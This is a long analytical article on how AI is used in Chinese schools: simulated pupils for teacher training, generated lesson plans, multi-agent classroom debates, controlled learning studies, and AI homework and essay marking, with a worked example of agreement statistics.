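In the simulation that Article 7 mentions, a language model plays one or more pupils, each with a profile of what the pupil knows and gets wrong. A convincing simulated class needs memory, planning and communication between several agents, according to *LLM Agents for Education* (2025), a survey of such systems. The teacher teaches and the simulated pupils respond, so a question that doesn't work takes no time from a real class. The teacher guidance suggests the same method for practising difficult questions, classroom emergencies and conversations with parents, but lists it under teachers' professional development rather than lesson preparation.

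In autumn 2025, 15 trainee teachers at an American university practised with "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader who had to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) reports that they talked to Josh five times, for 10 to 15 minutes each time, and produced 1,438 turns of conversation. Some found that Josh talked too much or was "too smart".

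This is a serious fault in such an exercise. A real child might pick any numerator between 2 and 7 and any denominator between 3 and 8, and get 5/6. That answer is correct, but the same rule would allow 3/7, which is far too small. The teacher has to uncover the faulty rule by asking the right questions, but there is no faulty rule to uncover if Josh explains the answer with common denominators.

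*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this drift from novice to expert as a threat to the validity of simulations, especially when developers only instruct a model to act like a beginner and leave its knowledge intact. Researchers at East China Normal University had related problems with simulated pupils in teacher training. According to *Teaching via LLM enhanced simulations*, the pupils responded slowly, handled complex classroom situations badly and were inconsistent in their thinking.

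Trainees still tend to like these systems. In *A multi-agent AI classroom based on dual-process reasoning hazards* (2026), eleven prospective physics teachers rated a simulated class on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they rated their willingness to recommend it at 4.55 and the realism of its pupils at 4.09, the lowest of the five ratings. The questionnaire recorded the impressions of a very small group and could not show whether anyone taught better afterwards.

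A simulation can also leave out the human teacher. *AgentSchool* (2026) simulates a middle-school geography lesson with three AI teachers: one adapts to the pupils, another plays a simpler role and a third follows a fixed script. It pairs each teacher with two kinds of simulated pupil and counts the pupils' misconceptions. The study comes closest to the wording of Article 7 because a fixed script is in effect a lesson plan. But a plan that leaves simulated pupils with few misconceptions may still confuse real ones, so before relying on the count, a teacher would need evidence that simulated and real pupils misunderstand the same things.

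*EducaSim* (2026), which deals with introductory programming courses, proposes a more modest use. Teachers take their notes on who joined in last week and what did not work, then recreate that situation with simulated pupils to practise a better response. For now, it seems sensible to use simulated pupils to rehearse the teacher's part of a lesson, rather than to predict how a real class will answer.

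### How good generated plans are

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) examined 310 lesson plans that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot generated in August 2024 for the 53 standards of the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They used short prompts because most of the ten local teachers they consulted would have done so. They sorted the plans' 2,230 activities by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks six kinds of thinking: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

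Remembering accounted for 45% of the activities, understanding for 21%, applying for 24% and the three highest levels for only 10%. Just over half of the activities therefore required more than recall, although much of the "applying" consisted of role plays in which pupils followed the teacher's directions. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson helped little. In Gemini's plans it cut the share of recall from 61% to 43%, but the share of creative activities also fell slightly, from 9% to 8%. About half of Gemini's more demanding tasks were optional extensions, which teachers short of time will probably drop first.

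*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) tested newer models by having ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok each write three plans for an hour's lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum. A program scored all fifteen plans and found no factual errors. It deducted points only for leaving out expected items, such as Planck's constant. However, the program mostly compared equations, constants and named concepts with reference values, so it could have missed a misleading explanation in plain words.

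The plans fitted the American science standards poorly. The models' average scores for similarity to the official wording ranged from 0.06 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu calls this "moderate" alignment, but by the study's own thresholds anything below 0.20 is weak. The prompts did not mention any standards, which partly explains the low scores. In each model's learning objectives, between 69% and 84% of the verbs belonged to the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, so the bias towards recall and basic understanding does not seem to be limited to the 2024 models or to civics.

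Older studies that Liu reviews found more mistakes. In 2024, Powell and Courchesne reported factual errors and invented resources in ChatGPT's science lesson plans for first-graders. Hu, Zheng and colleagues were more favourable in a Chinese study from the same year, *Teaching Plan Generation and Evaluation With GPT-4*. They had GPT-4 write high-school maths plans and judged it good at setting objectives, identifying priorities and organising activities. These findings are compatible because a clearly structured plan can still contain an invented source.

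Neither Trust and colleagues nor Liu compared the AI plans with plans by ordinary teachers, which is a serious gap. Trust and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level, so an AI plan full of recall tasks may be no worse than what a new teacher would write.

One experiment in Liu's review did make the comparison, using pupils' test scores. For five weeks, Karaman and Göksu taught maths to 24 third-graders from ChatGPT's plans and to 15 others from teachers' plans. The ChatGPT group's average rose from 38.4 to 61.2 and the other group's from 34.0 to 55.3, and the final scores did not differ significantly. Liu concludes that the AI plans were "at least as effective", which goes too far, since an experiment with 39 pupils can easily miss a real difference. The scores do make it unlikely that the AI plans were disastrous.

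Most of this research tests what a teacher gets from a short request. Mo gives the AI her school's requirements and her own plans, so she should get better results. Dornburg and Davin, whose study is also in Liu's review, found that more specific prompts with criteria for a good lesson produced more complete and coherent language-teaching plans. No study has yet measured the quality of plans made with Mo's method in Chinese schools.

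### Do generated plans make teachers alike?

A teacher told Guangming Daily that AI gives only standardised answers, and that lessons always adjusted to its advice might lose their style and spirit. The worry is that generated plans resemble one another and that teachers who use them gradually lose their own way of teaching.

There is good evidence that AI-generated teaching materials tend to be alike. Trust and colleagues found almost the same sequence in every AI-generated civics plan, from an introduction through a series of activities to a reflection, whether the topic was the branches of government or political protest. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and essay comments from six models with human work. The AI output was 78% more alike than the human output on a measure of shared wording, and 51% more alike on a measure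 of shared meaning. Telling the models to vary their answers changed the wording more than the kind of task, and most maths problems still required a calculation. However, the human problems came from a carefully designed curriculum, and an ordinary teacher's worksheets might be more repetitive.

Experts quoted in 光明日报 warn that long reliance on AI may dull teachers' judgement, but the newspaper cites no study that followed teachers over time. Such a study would have to compare teachers who use AI with similar teachers who do not, because a uniform textbook and shared exams make lessons alike even without AI.

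Jin's rule that teachers must develop their own framework before using AI addresses this worry. Jin also recommends keeping some work free of AI, such as setting questions and writing reflections on lessons, and considers it a warning sign if a teacher can't design a lesson without it. Dou Wentao, the Beijing teacher, tried a similar rule on pupils. When groups in Dou's class had to plan a study trip, several produced nearly identical proposals. Dou then required every group to draw a mind map and make a rough plan before using AI, and the proposals became more distinct. This is one teacher's account of one class, and it concerns pupils' homework rather than lesson preparation, but the Chinese reports contain nothing closer to a test of Jin's rule.

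*AI Predicting Lesson Plans* (Bialik, Jackson and Dietiker, 2026) provides some support for Mo's approach. The researchers gave ChatGPT-o3 earlier plans by two high-school maths teachers with different styles, and an interview with each. The plans it then wrote for other textbook material closely resembled the teachers' own, for example in how they introduced new content. Given enough material, a model can therefore imitate an individual teacher's style, at least for these two teachers. But it also copies any weaknesses in that style. If Mo's old plans had relied heavily on recall, the new ones probably would too.

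Drafting a lesson before using AI gives the teacher a chance to rethink it, which uploading an old plan does not. In a 2025 national report, 81% of teachers said AI saves them preparation time. Drafting first uses up some of that time, so the teachers who need it most have the strongest reason to skip the draft.

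## AI taking part in the lesson

When teachers use AI to prepare a lesson, they can check its output and discard mistakes beforehand. During class, the output often goes straight to the pupils, who may hear a wrong answer before the teacher can correct it. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partner agencies nevertheless want AI systems to "participate in teaching processes", and Article 7 does not specify what the systems should do. The examples in Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) and in 中国教育报 show AI systems in four roles.

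| Role | Who operates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Display or simulation | The teacher | Generated pictures of local customs in a Guizhou writing lesson |
| Pupils' tool | The pupils | Shenyang pupils generate portraits of Zhuge Liang, the strategist in a classic novel |
| Character | The system, in a part the teacher has chosen | English-speaking characters for conversation practice |
| Feedback assistant | The system, using work that pupils submit | Comments on brushwork in calligraphy; checks of pupils' program code |

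Teachers have the most control over a display, because they can check it beforehand. In the other roles, nobody can review every output before pupils see it, so the teacher can only set the system up well and correct its mistakes afterwards. When an image generator drew a character called Kitty as a cat, Lu Yuxiao, an English teacher in Shenyang, used the picture to explain the limits of machine understanding. This works when the mistake is obvious, but pupils are much less likely to notice a wrong comment on their grammar.

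AI's role also affects how much thinking pupils have to do. At the training session in Hebei, an art teacher suggested having AI play Leonardo da Vinci and discuss paintings with pupils, who find it hard to put a picture's beauty into words. When Ge Liya, who led the session, asked what might go wrong, the teacher wondered whether AI would end up finding the words for them. Ge proposed that AI instead paint from the pupils' descriptions, which would make it a tool rather than a character and require pupils to find more precise words to get a better painting. Cao Wanying's pupils in Shenyang had a similar task. To get a convincing portrait of Zhuge Liang, they needed to discuss his appearance, clothing and historical setting.

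### Virtual experiments

Article 7 also calls for "highly interactive virtual simulation experiments". In a virtual experiment, a pupil changes a condition, such as the length of a pendulum, and a program calculates and shows the result. This is useful when the real experiment is dangerous, slow or expensive. Programmers used to write each simulation by hand, but a language model can now produce one as a web page from a short description.

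*CogEvol* (2026), from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes models trained to generate interactive pages. The median time to generate a page is 59 seconds, fast enough for a teacher to request one during a lesson. Reliability has been a bigger problem. When the developers ran 117,309 pages from an earlier production model in a browser, 21.7% had serious failures, such as crashing at the start or not responding to any control. Their new 27-billion-parameter model had no such failures in a test of 500 pages, but human testers found 10% of pages unusable in a much smaller check.

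A browser test can show that a simulation's slider works, but not that the science is right. For example, a simulated pendulum might swing faster when a pupil makes the weight heavier. The controls would all work, but the pupil would learn something false, because a real pendulum's swing time depends on its length, not its weight. A physics teacher would notice the error within a minute of trying the page, which is a good reason to generate and try it before class rather than in front of the pupils.

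*CogEvol* cites decades of classroom research on the benefits of interactive materials, but its own tests measure the quality of the pages, not what pupils learn from them. There seems to be no controlled study yet, in China or elsewhere, of AI-generated experiments in ordinary school lessons. Such a study should compare AI-generated experiments with real ones where schools can afford them, because pupils who only move sliders don't practise handling equipment or dealing with messy measurements.

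### Three scientists in a biology lesson

Zhu Mingkun, a biology teacher at Guangdong Experimental High School, turned a lesson on evolution into a debate. Pupils tend to remember the theory's conclusions but cannot explain the argument for them. Zhu used OpenMAIC, an open-source platform from Tsinghua, to set up three AI agents to play scientists from rival schools of thought. 中国教育报 reports that the agents argued over each piece of evidence and that pupils could join in at any time. The pupils had to judge which explanation was more credible, and in doing so learn what each theory could and could not explain.

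The newspaper does not name the three schools, so this example of a debate is invented. Suppose the agents play Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits acquired through use; Charles Darwin; and Motoo Kimura, who argued that most changes in genes spread by chance. The teacher presents an experiment by August Weismann, who cut the tails off mice for several generations and found that their young still grew normal tails. The Darwin agent counts this against Lamarck. The Lamarck agent replies that losing a tail to a knife is different from not using it. The Kimura agent has little to add, because Kimura's theory is about molecules. Pupils then have to decide whether the Lamarck agent's reply deals with the evidence.

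The example also contains a mistake that few pupils would catch. The real Darwin believed that animals could inherit some effects of use and disuse, so an agent that gives the modern textbook view would misrepresent him. The simulated pupil Josh was similarly "too smart" for his part. Three equally confident speakers may also make their theories seem equally well supported, so the teacher needs to end the lesson by explaining what biologists think today.

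中国教育报 does not report whether Zhu's pupils became better at explaining the theory. The most informative comparison would be with a class that held the same debate using role cards, with pupils playing the scientists. The agents can probably provide more information and never run out of arguments, but with role cards the pupils argue for themselves, which may be the better exercise.

### How a system with several agents works

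OpenMAIC grew out of MAIC, short for "Massive AI-empowered Course". *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a trial of MAIC with more than 500 students at Tsinghua. To prepare a course, a teacher uploads slides. A model that reads text and images describes each slide and arranges its main points in a tree, and another model writes the lecture. The lecture is stored as a series of actions, such as "read script" with the words to read aloud, or "ask question" with the question. The teacher has to check and correct the result.

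The characters are usually the same language model with different instructions. The companion paper by Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2024), *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents*, describes a teacher, an assistant and four classmates: a class clown, a deep thinker, a note taker and an inquisitive mind. A hidden manager agent decides whose turn it is to speak so that the six don't talk over one another.

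At each step, the manager receives the material taught so far, the conversation so far and the list of roles. It then selects which agent acts next and what that agent does. Any agent can talk, but only the teacher agent can move to the next slide. The system then waits until the student says something or a set time runs out, and the manager selects again. A debate like Zhu's mainly needs different instructions for the agents. OpenMAIC (2026) includes a "roundtable debate" for agents with different personas.

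Choosing the next speaker is hard. Yu and colleagues asked experienced teachers and assistants which action they would have chosen in 500 classroom situations, and concluded that the manager's agreement with them was still "below optimal levels". The artificial classmates seem to encourage students to talk. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the students' average message fell from 18.9 words to 13.9 in a course on AI, and from 15.5 to 8.2 in a course on study skills. This part of the study had only 48 participants and measured how much they wrote and how they rated the experience, not how much they learned.

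Many of the Tsinghua students did not want to take part and preferred a "continuous mode", in which the agents hold the class among themselves while the student watches. A system built for interaction can therefore become a lecture given by several agents. One student had switched to this mode after saying something and getting no response from the AI.

MAIC was also designed for one student with several agents, rather than for a school class. If 45 pupils share a screen, the manager's pause gives one or two of them a chance to speak. If each pupil has a device, everyone can speak, but the teacher can follow only a few of the 45 separate debates. 中国教育报 does not report which arrangement Zhu used.

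### What controlled studies have found

The most relevant experiment from China, *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tested an AI lecturer. The researchers randomly assigned 140 undergraduates in Beijing to a human teacher, recorded lectures with a separate chatbot, or an AI teacher on MAIC that they could interrupt with questions. All three groups had the same slides and script, and the AI spoke in a copy of the human teacher's voice. The researchers analysed data from 125 students after excluding 15 who gave nearly the same answer throughout the questionnaire.

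The students took a 22-question test immediately afterwards, and the researchers kept 16 of the questions for the score after a statistical check. The AI group's share of correct answers was 0.128 higher than the human-taught group's, a difference of about two questions. Qin and colleagues write that the AI group also beat the recorded-lecture group by 0.112, but their results table gives 0.112 as the recorded-lecture group's lead over the human-taught group. If the table is right, the AI group led the recorded-lecture group by only 0.016, about a quarter of a question. Most of the benefit would then come from studying at one's own pace, which doesn't require an AI teacher. The human teacher also had to follow a fixed script, and so could not do much of what makes a good teacher better than a recording.

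The trial closest to Article 7 took place in Sierra Leone, where teachers used AI in their ordinary lessons. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that Google's LearnLM Team randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms in grades 7 and 8 either to use Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. After eight weeks, the pupils with AI scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. This is a good result for two months, but Chinese schools have different teachers, equipment and exams, so they may not get the same one.

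*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, also reports larger effects from adding AI to teaching than from replacing the teacher with it. The estimated difference between groups in standard deviations (*g*) was 0.68 when AI supplemented regular teaching, 0.21 when pupils used it on its own and 0.09 when it replaced the teacher. These figures come from different studies with different pupils and tests, and 17 of the studies did not assign participants at random, so part of the gap may have other causes. They still support the cautious reading of Article 7, in which the teacher runs the lesson and AI takes over parts of it.

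### Does the order of use decide the effect?

Zhang Weichun, of the educational technology association, told 光明日报 that AI can either do pupils' work for them or help them grow, depending on the order of use and not on the tool. Zhang had watched a ninth-grade geometry lesson on folding a circle in which the teacher gave the pupils a few minutes to work out the path of a moving point on paper before explaining anything. An AI animation at the start would have removed those minutes, which Zhang thinks may have been worth more than the next twenty minutes of explanation.

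In a simple problem of that kind, pupils fold a paper circle of radius *r* so that a point on the edge lands on the centre, repeat this from other directions, and work out what path the midpoint of the crease follows. The crease always lies halfway between the centre and the point's original position on the edge, so its midpoint stays *r*/2 from the centre and follows a circle of that radius. An animation would show this circle in seconds, but pupils could watch it without asking why the distance stays the same.

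Zhang makes the same argument about compositions. If AI writes the first draft, pupils learn only to change the wording. If they write it themselves and then ask AI for comments, they have to decide what they most want to say and which comments to accept.

Dou Wentao's class at Beijing National Day School seems to support the argument. The groups' study-trip projects were nearly identical at first, but became more distinct once the pupils had to plan before using AI. One group then designed a route through the ethnic cultures of Yunnan, and another planned a tour of revolutionary sites with the history, transport and learning aims for every stop. But the groups had just seen that their first projects were alike, which might have been enough to make them try something different. More varied projects also do not prove that the pupils learned more.

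Experiments give stronger evidence that it matters how pupils use AI than that it matters when they start using it. In a study reviewed in *Experimental Evidence*, 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering with an AI assistant or with lecture slides alone. Students who had a framework for questioning the assistant scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with only slides, while students who used the same assistant without the framework scored just 0.09 higher. This supports Zhang's point about the tool, but the framework covered how to ask questions, not when to start using the assistant.

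There is little direct evidence on whether students learn more when they reason before consulting AI. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 49% of students thought the timing of AI use made a "big difference" to learning. However, their courses had taught them to reason first and consult AI later, and the survey recorded only their opinions. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) describes a "constraint-first" system that makes students state and justify a position before the AI responds. Its literature review found no earlier study that tested this idea by measuring learning in a real course.

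Letting pupils try a problem before they get help can also fail. Research on teaching has long dealt with the choice between giving help and withholding it so that pupils learn more, which *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls the "assistance dilemma". A pupil who does not see that folding keeps distances equal may just stare at the paper during the minutes Zhang considers valuable. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which having to choose how to study overwhelmed less-prepared learners. These learners may need a hint before they can make a useful attempt.

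Pupils can also use AI first and still do the work themselves. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) tested a voice-based AI partner that students talked to before a class discussion. It was designed to make students talk, so they could rehearse an argument with it but still had to defend that argument in class. In Zhu's lesson, too, the agents spoke first and the pupils did the judging. Having pupils go first is a useful rule when AI would otherwise supply the answer, as with the animation or the draft. More generally, the teacher has to decide which step the lesson is meant to teach and make sure that pupils take that step themselves.

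### The "cognitive short-circuit"

Yu Shengquan of Beijing Normal University told Xinhua that if AI takes over tasks designed to develop children's thinking, it could cause a "cognitive short-circuit" during a critical stage of development, in which the child gets from question to answer without the reasoning in between. Yu also considers human-machine collaboration increasingly important and does not oppose AI in class.

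The warning contains two claims that need different tests. One is that pupils who let AI do the reasoning do not learn to reason. To test this, researchers could randomly assign classes to see the AI animation first, to see it after their own attempt, or to work without AI, with equal time for all. Some weeks later, every pupil would solve a new problem without help, which might involve folding the edge only halfway to the centre. Pupils who understood the first problem can work out that the midpoint of the crease is 3*r*/4 from the centre, while those who only remember the picture will probably answer *r*/2. If the group that saw the animation first did as well as the others, this would be evidence against Yu's claim.

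The nearest existing result only partly supports the claim. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied 153 students learning to write proofs. Those randomly assigned earlier access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but their scores on an exam without AI were neither significantly higher nor significantly lower. The early access covered only two homework assignments, and the students were probably much older than the children Yu has in mind.

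Yu also claims that childhood is a critical stage, which suggests that pupils could not easily make up the loss later. To test this, researchers would have to follow children of different ages for years, then give those who had fallen behind ordinary teaching to see whether they caught up. The ministry's planned survey of about 100,000 people could run long enough. But unless the ministry also assigns schools at random to different ways of using AI, it will be hard to tell whether AI weakened pupils' reasoning or pupils who already found reasoning difficult relied on AI more.

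## Marking homework

The plan treats AI marking as ready to spread, and Chinese schools were already testing it by 2018. Chen reported that year in *China's schools are quietly using AI to mark students' essays* that one school in four was testing an essay-marking system, according to scientists in the government programme.

Many schools now have a marking machine, an office device that scans paper homework, marks it with AI and prints or reports the results. At the Changsha trade fair in November 2026, staff told the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* that their machine could mark a whole class's homework in as little as five minutes. It prints the marks on the pupils' original sheets, so they can go on writing by hand.

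### From a sheet of paper to a report

Suppose a pupil is solving 3(x − 2) = 12 and writes three lines: 3x − 2 = 12, 3x = 14 and x = 14/3. The right answer is 6. The pupil forgot to multiply the 2 by 3 but got the other steps right. To mark this well, a system has to scan the page, find the three lines, read them, match them to the right question, check them, identify the mistake and report it to the teacher.

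Scanning is the easiest step, though shadows, slanted pages and missing sheets can spoil it. Finding the answers on the page is harder. *HG-Bench* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general AI models on 500 samples of Chinese school homework. The models had to draw a box around each answer and each step of the working. A box counted as correct if it overlapped closely enough with one drawn by a person, and models lost points for missed answers and misplaced boxes.

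On a scale from 0 to 100, no model scored above 55.22 for whole answers or 48.22 for single steps. Some models drew boxes around blank paper, merged two steps into one or put an answer on the wrong page. Mathematics and science were hardest, because the working often does not run from top to bottom. A much smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained on about 10,000 examples reached 74.97 and 72.26, so specialised systems can do considerably better. A school's machine may also store the layout of a printed worksheet, which should make it more reliable on that worksheet than on loose pages from an exercise book.

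Next the system reads the handwriting. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), from the University of Illinois, found that 87% of the best model's marking errors came from misreading the student's work, not from misapplying the marking criteria. Some misreadings do no harm, but a lost minus sign can make a right answer look wrong. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) calculates the share of misreadings that lead to a wrong mark. It also describes a remedy in which experts list the typical misreadings, the system flags answers that may contain one, and a person or another model marks those answers again.

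*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) seems to contradict the Illinois result. The models marked fully correct handwritten solutions with almost no error, but were much less accurate on imperfect ones. The study concludes that they mainly struggled to reason about partial credit, since they could evidently read the handwriting. However, some of these apparent reasoning errors may be reading errors. Correct solutions are easier to read because a model that can solve the problem can guess an unclear symbol, but the same kind of guess in a faulty solution may replace the pupil's mistake with the right answer. If the correct answer is 3x − 6, for example, the model might read a pupil's untidy 2 as a 6.

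If a question has a fixed answer, the system compares the pupil's answer with a key. The key has to allow for equivalents, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or the system will mark a right answer wrong. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), models marked 288 handwritten arithmetic answers by pupils in Ghana with 95% accuracy, close to human performance. They occasionally made mistakes that a teacher would be unlikely to make, and the models had much more trouble with pupils' mathematical drawings.

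An answer key would give the pupil in the example no marks. A rubric, which lists what each mark is for, might offer one mark for removing the bracket, one for isolating the term with x and one for the answer. The pupil would then earn the mark for isolating the term. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the model should judge each criterion separately. If it produces one overall score, it may add up the marks wrongly, apply its standard inconsistently or give a score that nobody can explain. The study tests the method on a Belgian mathematics entrance exam for engineering students.

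Finally, the system sorts the errors and reports them. Li Jian, a maths teacher in Beijing, uses the report to call on pupils who got a question wrong, according to *新学期，教师办公室里多了一台AI新装备* (2026) in 中国教育报. English teachers at a school in Wuhan adjust their lessons to the shared errors that the machine finds in dictations. Any mistake the system made earlier carries through to the report. If the machine reads several pupils' 2s as 6s, its report will wrongly show that the class understands brackets. Even with an accurate report, the teacher can't tell whether a pupil left out a multiplication from haste or from ignorance.

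### Agreement with human markers

Researchers usually compare a system's marks with a human marker's. Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same mark from both. It is easy to understand, but it treats small and large differences the same, and it can make a system that gives every answer the most common mark look better than it is.

Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. For each answer, the researcher squares the gap between the two marks and then adds up the squares. The researcher divides this total by the total to be expected if the system had dealt out its marks at random, and subtracts the result from 1:

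κ = 1 − (squared gaps observed ÷ squared gaps expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows an invented example with ten answers, each worth up to two marks.

| Marker | Marks for the ten answers | Exact agreement with teacher | Squared gaps observed | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 | – | – | – | – |
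| System A | 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 2 2 2 | 80% | 2 | 12 | 0.83 |
| System B | 0 0 2 1 1 1 1 0 2 2 | 80% | 8 | 12 | 0.33 |
| System C | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 40% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The 12 for system A comes from pairing each of the teacher's ten marks with each of the system's ten, adding up the squared differences of the hundred pairs, which makes 120, and dividing by ten. Systems A and B make two mistakes each, but B gives full marks to a worthless answer and no marks to a perfect one, so its kappa is much lower. System C doesn't read the answers, yet it gives the same mark as the teacher four times out of ten.

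A high kappa shows only that a system agrees with a particular marker. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the original examiner of a set of undergraduate papers. Two other lecturers also marked the test answers. The best model reached a kappa of 0.727 with the examiner, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.551. The model had been fine-tuned for these exams, so it had probably picked up the examiner's habits, which the two lecturers did not share. Its higher kappa therefore does not necessarily make it the better marker.

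The low agreement between the human markers is the more useful result for schools. If two qualified people often disagree about an answer, a machine can't agree closely with both, and a parent who disputes a mark may have a point whether a person or a machine gave it.

*Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese* (2025) reports that a specially trained version of ChatGPT accurately scored students' short written explanations in Chinese on seven science tasks. Its accuracy was related to how students wrote. Comprehensive answers are often less simple and clear, so a pupil who knows more but writes confusingly may be harder to mark than one who writes a single clear sentence.

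### What 99% accuracy means

Vendors report much higher figures. In a promotional article on Xinhua's website, China Unicom's Hangzhou branch (2026) says its marking system is over 99% accurate on questions with fixed answers and over 98% accurate on open questions and essays. The company says the system covers all subjects and serves more than 1,500 teachers and pupils at primary schools in three of the city's districts. It does not explain how it measured accuracy.

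In the earlier example of 45 pupils with 20 items each, 99% accuracy would leave about nine wrong marks among the 900 in every assignment. If the errors fall at random, about eight pupils will have at least one. With an assignment every school day, that makes 45 wrong marks a week, or one per pupil on average. A tired teacher might do worse. Most people would probably accept nine errors in a vocabulary exercise.

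It matters which nine they are. Suppose the pupils got 810 items right and 90 wrong. If all nine errors are wrong answers that the machine ticked, it has missed a tenth of the pupils' mistakes, which are what the teacher most needs to know about. Pupils will complain about an undeserved cross but seldom about an undeserved tick, so these errors are also the least likely to come to light. A machine that ticked everything would still be 90% accurate. Schools would learn more from separate figures for the share of right answers that the machine accepts and the share of wrong answers that it catches.

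The 98% figure for essays is harder to interpret, because an essay has no single correct mark. The company would have to say whose marks it compared the AI's with, and how close they had to be to count as accurate. A teacher at Zijingang Primary School in Hangzhou compared AI marks with her own for 45 essays. According to 电脑报少年派's *同一篇作文不同平台分差超20分，AI批改作文标准在哪儿* (2026), 20 were similar, 10 differed a little and 15 differed a lot. This was one teacher with one class, and perhaps a different product, but if a third of AI marks differed this much, a teacher would have many essays to mark again.

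### Six products and eighteen essays

In July 2026, People's Daily Online (人民网) published *AI批改作文，什么评分标准？* (2026), an investigation of essay-marking tools. A reporter ran 18 essays by pupils in grades three to eight through six popular products. According to 电脑报少年派, the highest and lowest marks for the same essay were usually 8 to 15 points apart and sometimes more than 20. When the reporter resubmitted an unchanged essay, its mark changed by up to 10 points, and an essay could drop from the top category in the morning to "good" in the afternoon. The reporter phoned the companies several times to ask about their criteria and training data but had no clear answer by publication.

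Eighteen essays is a small sample, and the differences between the products' marks do not show which product was right. Six teachers might also have disagreed. The changes on resubmission are a more serious problem, because a product that gives the same text two different marks can't be right both times, and this is clear even without a teacher's mark for comparison.

Consistent marks can still be wrong. A team led by the University of Cambridge had three AI models mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities, and each essay got almost the same mark every time. But even with the full marking criteria, the models matched the human examiners' degree class only 35% to 65% of the time, according to *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗* (2026) in the newspaper 科技日报. The models pulled marks towards the middle, like a milder version of system C above, so they were least accurate on the best and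 weakest essays. A Chinese teacher who relied on such marks could overlook the pupils who most need help.

Part of the variation comes from what teachers ask for. Yijin Primary School in Hangzhou tried a paid product but decided not to buy it, because the results depended mainly on the teacher's instructions. Its teachers now use free general models. Qiu Yunxia, who leads the Chinese-language teachers there, told the Zhejiang news outlet 潮新闻 (*AI批改作文靠谱吗？*, 2026) that she never has AI judge whether feelings are "sincere". If the unit is about expressing feelings through actions, she tells the AI to look for at least three descriptions of actions, which it can check and pupils can count for themselves.

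### A wrong method, a travel essay and a plain sentence

Xinhua reports that educators consider current systems weak at assessing pupils' reasoning in some maths problems. If a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, the answer, 1/4, is correct but the method is invalid. A system that uses only an answer key would give full marks, as would a teacher who looked only at the last line. A system with a rubric for the working could catch the error, but only if it detects the crossed-out sixes and does not mistake them for a correction. Teachers can protect against this by setting fractions for which the invalid method gives a wrong answer. Crossing out the threes in 13/39, for example, gives 1/9 instead of 1/3, so an answer key is enough to catch the error.

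The educators mentioned travel essays as another weakness, though Xinhua gives no reason. Part of the reason may be that these essays mix genres. *EssayBench* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of essay in Chinese schools (argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository) and argues that each needs its own criteria. A travel essay can easily combine three of them. If a pupil writes about a day at West Lake but spends most of the page on a grandfather who fell asleep in the boat, the essay is weak as description because it leaves out the lake, but strong as narrative because it focuses on the one event worth telling. The teacher knows which genre the class was practising, but the system can take this into account only if the teacher has entered it.

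Plain writing is probably the most serious case, because the pupil has done nothing wrong. In Changsha, a third-grader wrote about a grandmother's vegetable garden in the country. The teacher gave the essay 37 out of 40, but an AI system gave it 28 and called the language flat and short of rhetorical devices, 电脑报少年派 reports. The child asked whether it had been a mistake to write down their real feelings. In the British study, all three models similarly gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complicated sentences.

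Original wording can suffer in the same way. A pupil at Shengli Primary School in Hangzhou wrote that a bright light made something dull "ache". The AI suggested calling the light "dazzling", which is more common and less interesting. The teacher, Huang Jiajia, told 潮新闻 that she deleted the suggestion and adjusted the mark by hand. She could do so because teachers at the school review every essay after the AI marks it.

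Human marking also contributes to the bias. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the marks that three human readers gave to six student essays and 24 AI essays in Korean, using a rubric with 16 criteria. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The students scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on these criteria. The study is small, with only six student essays, but it suggests why better training may not cure the bias: a system that learns from human marks will learn correctness more easily than originality, because people mark correctness more consistently.

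### Writing to please the algorithm

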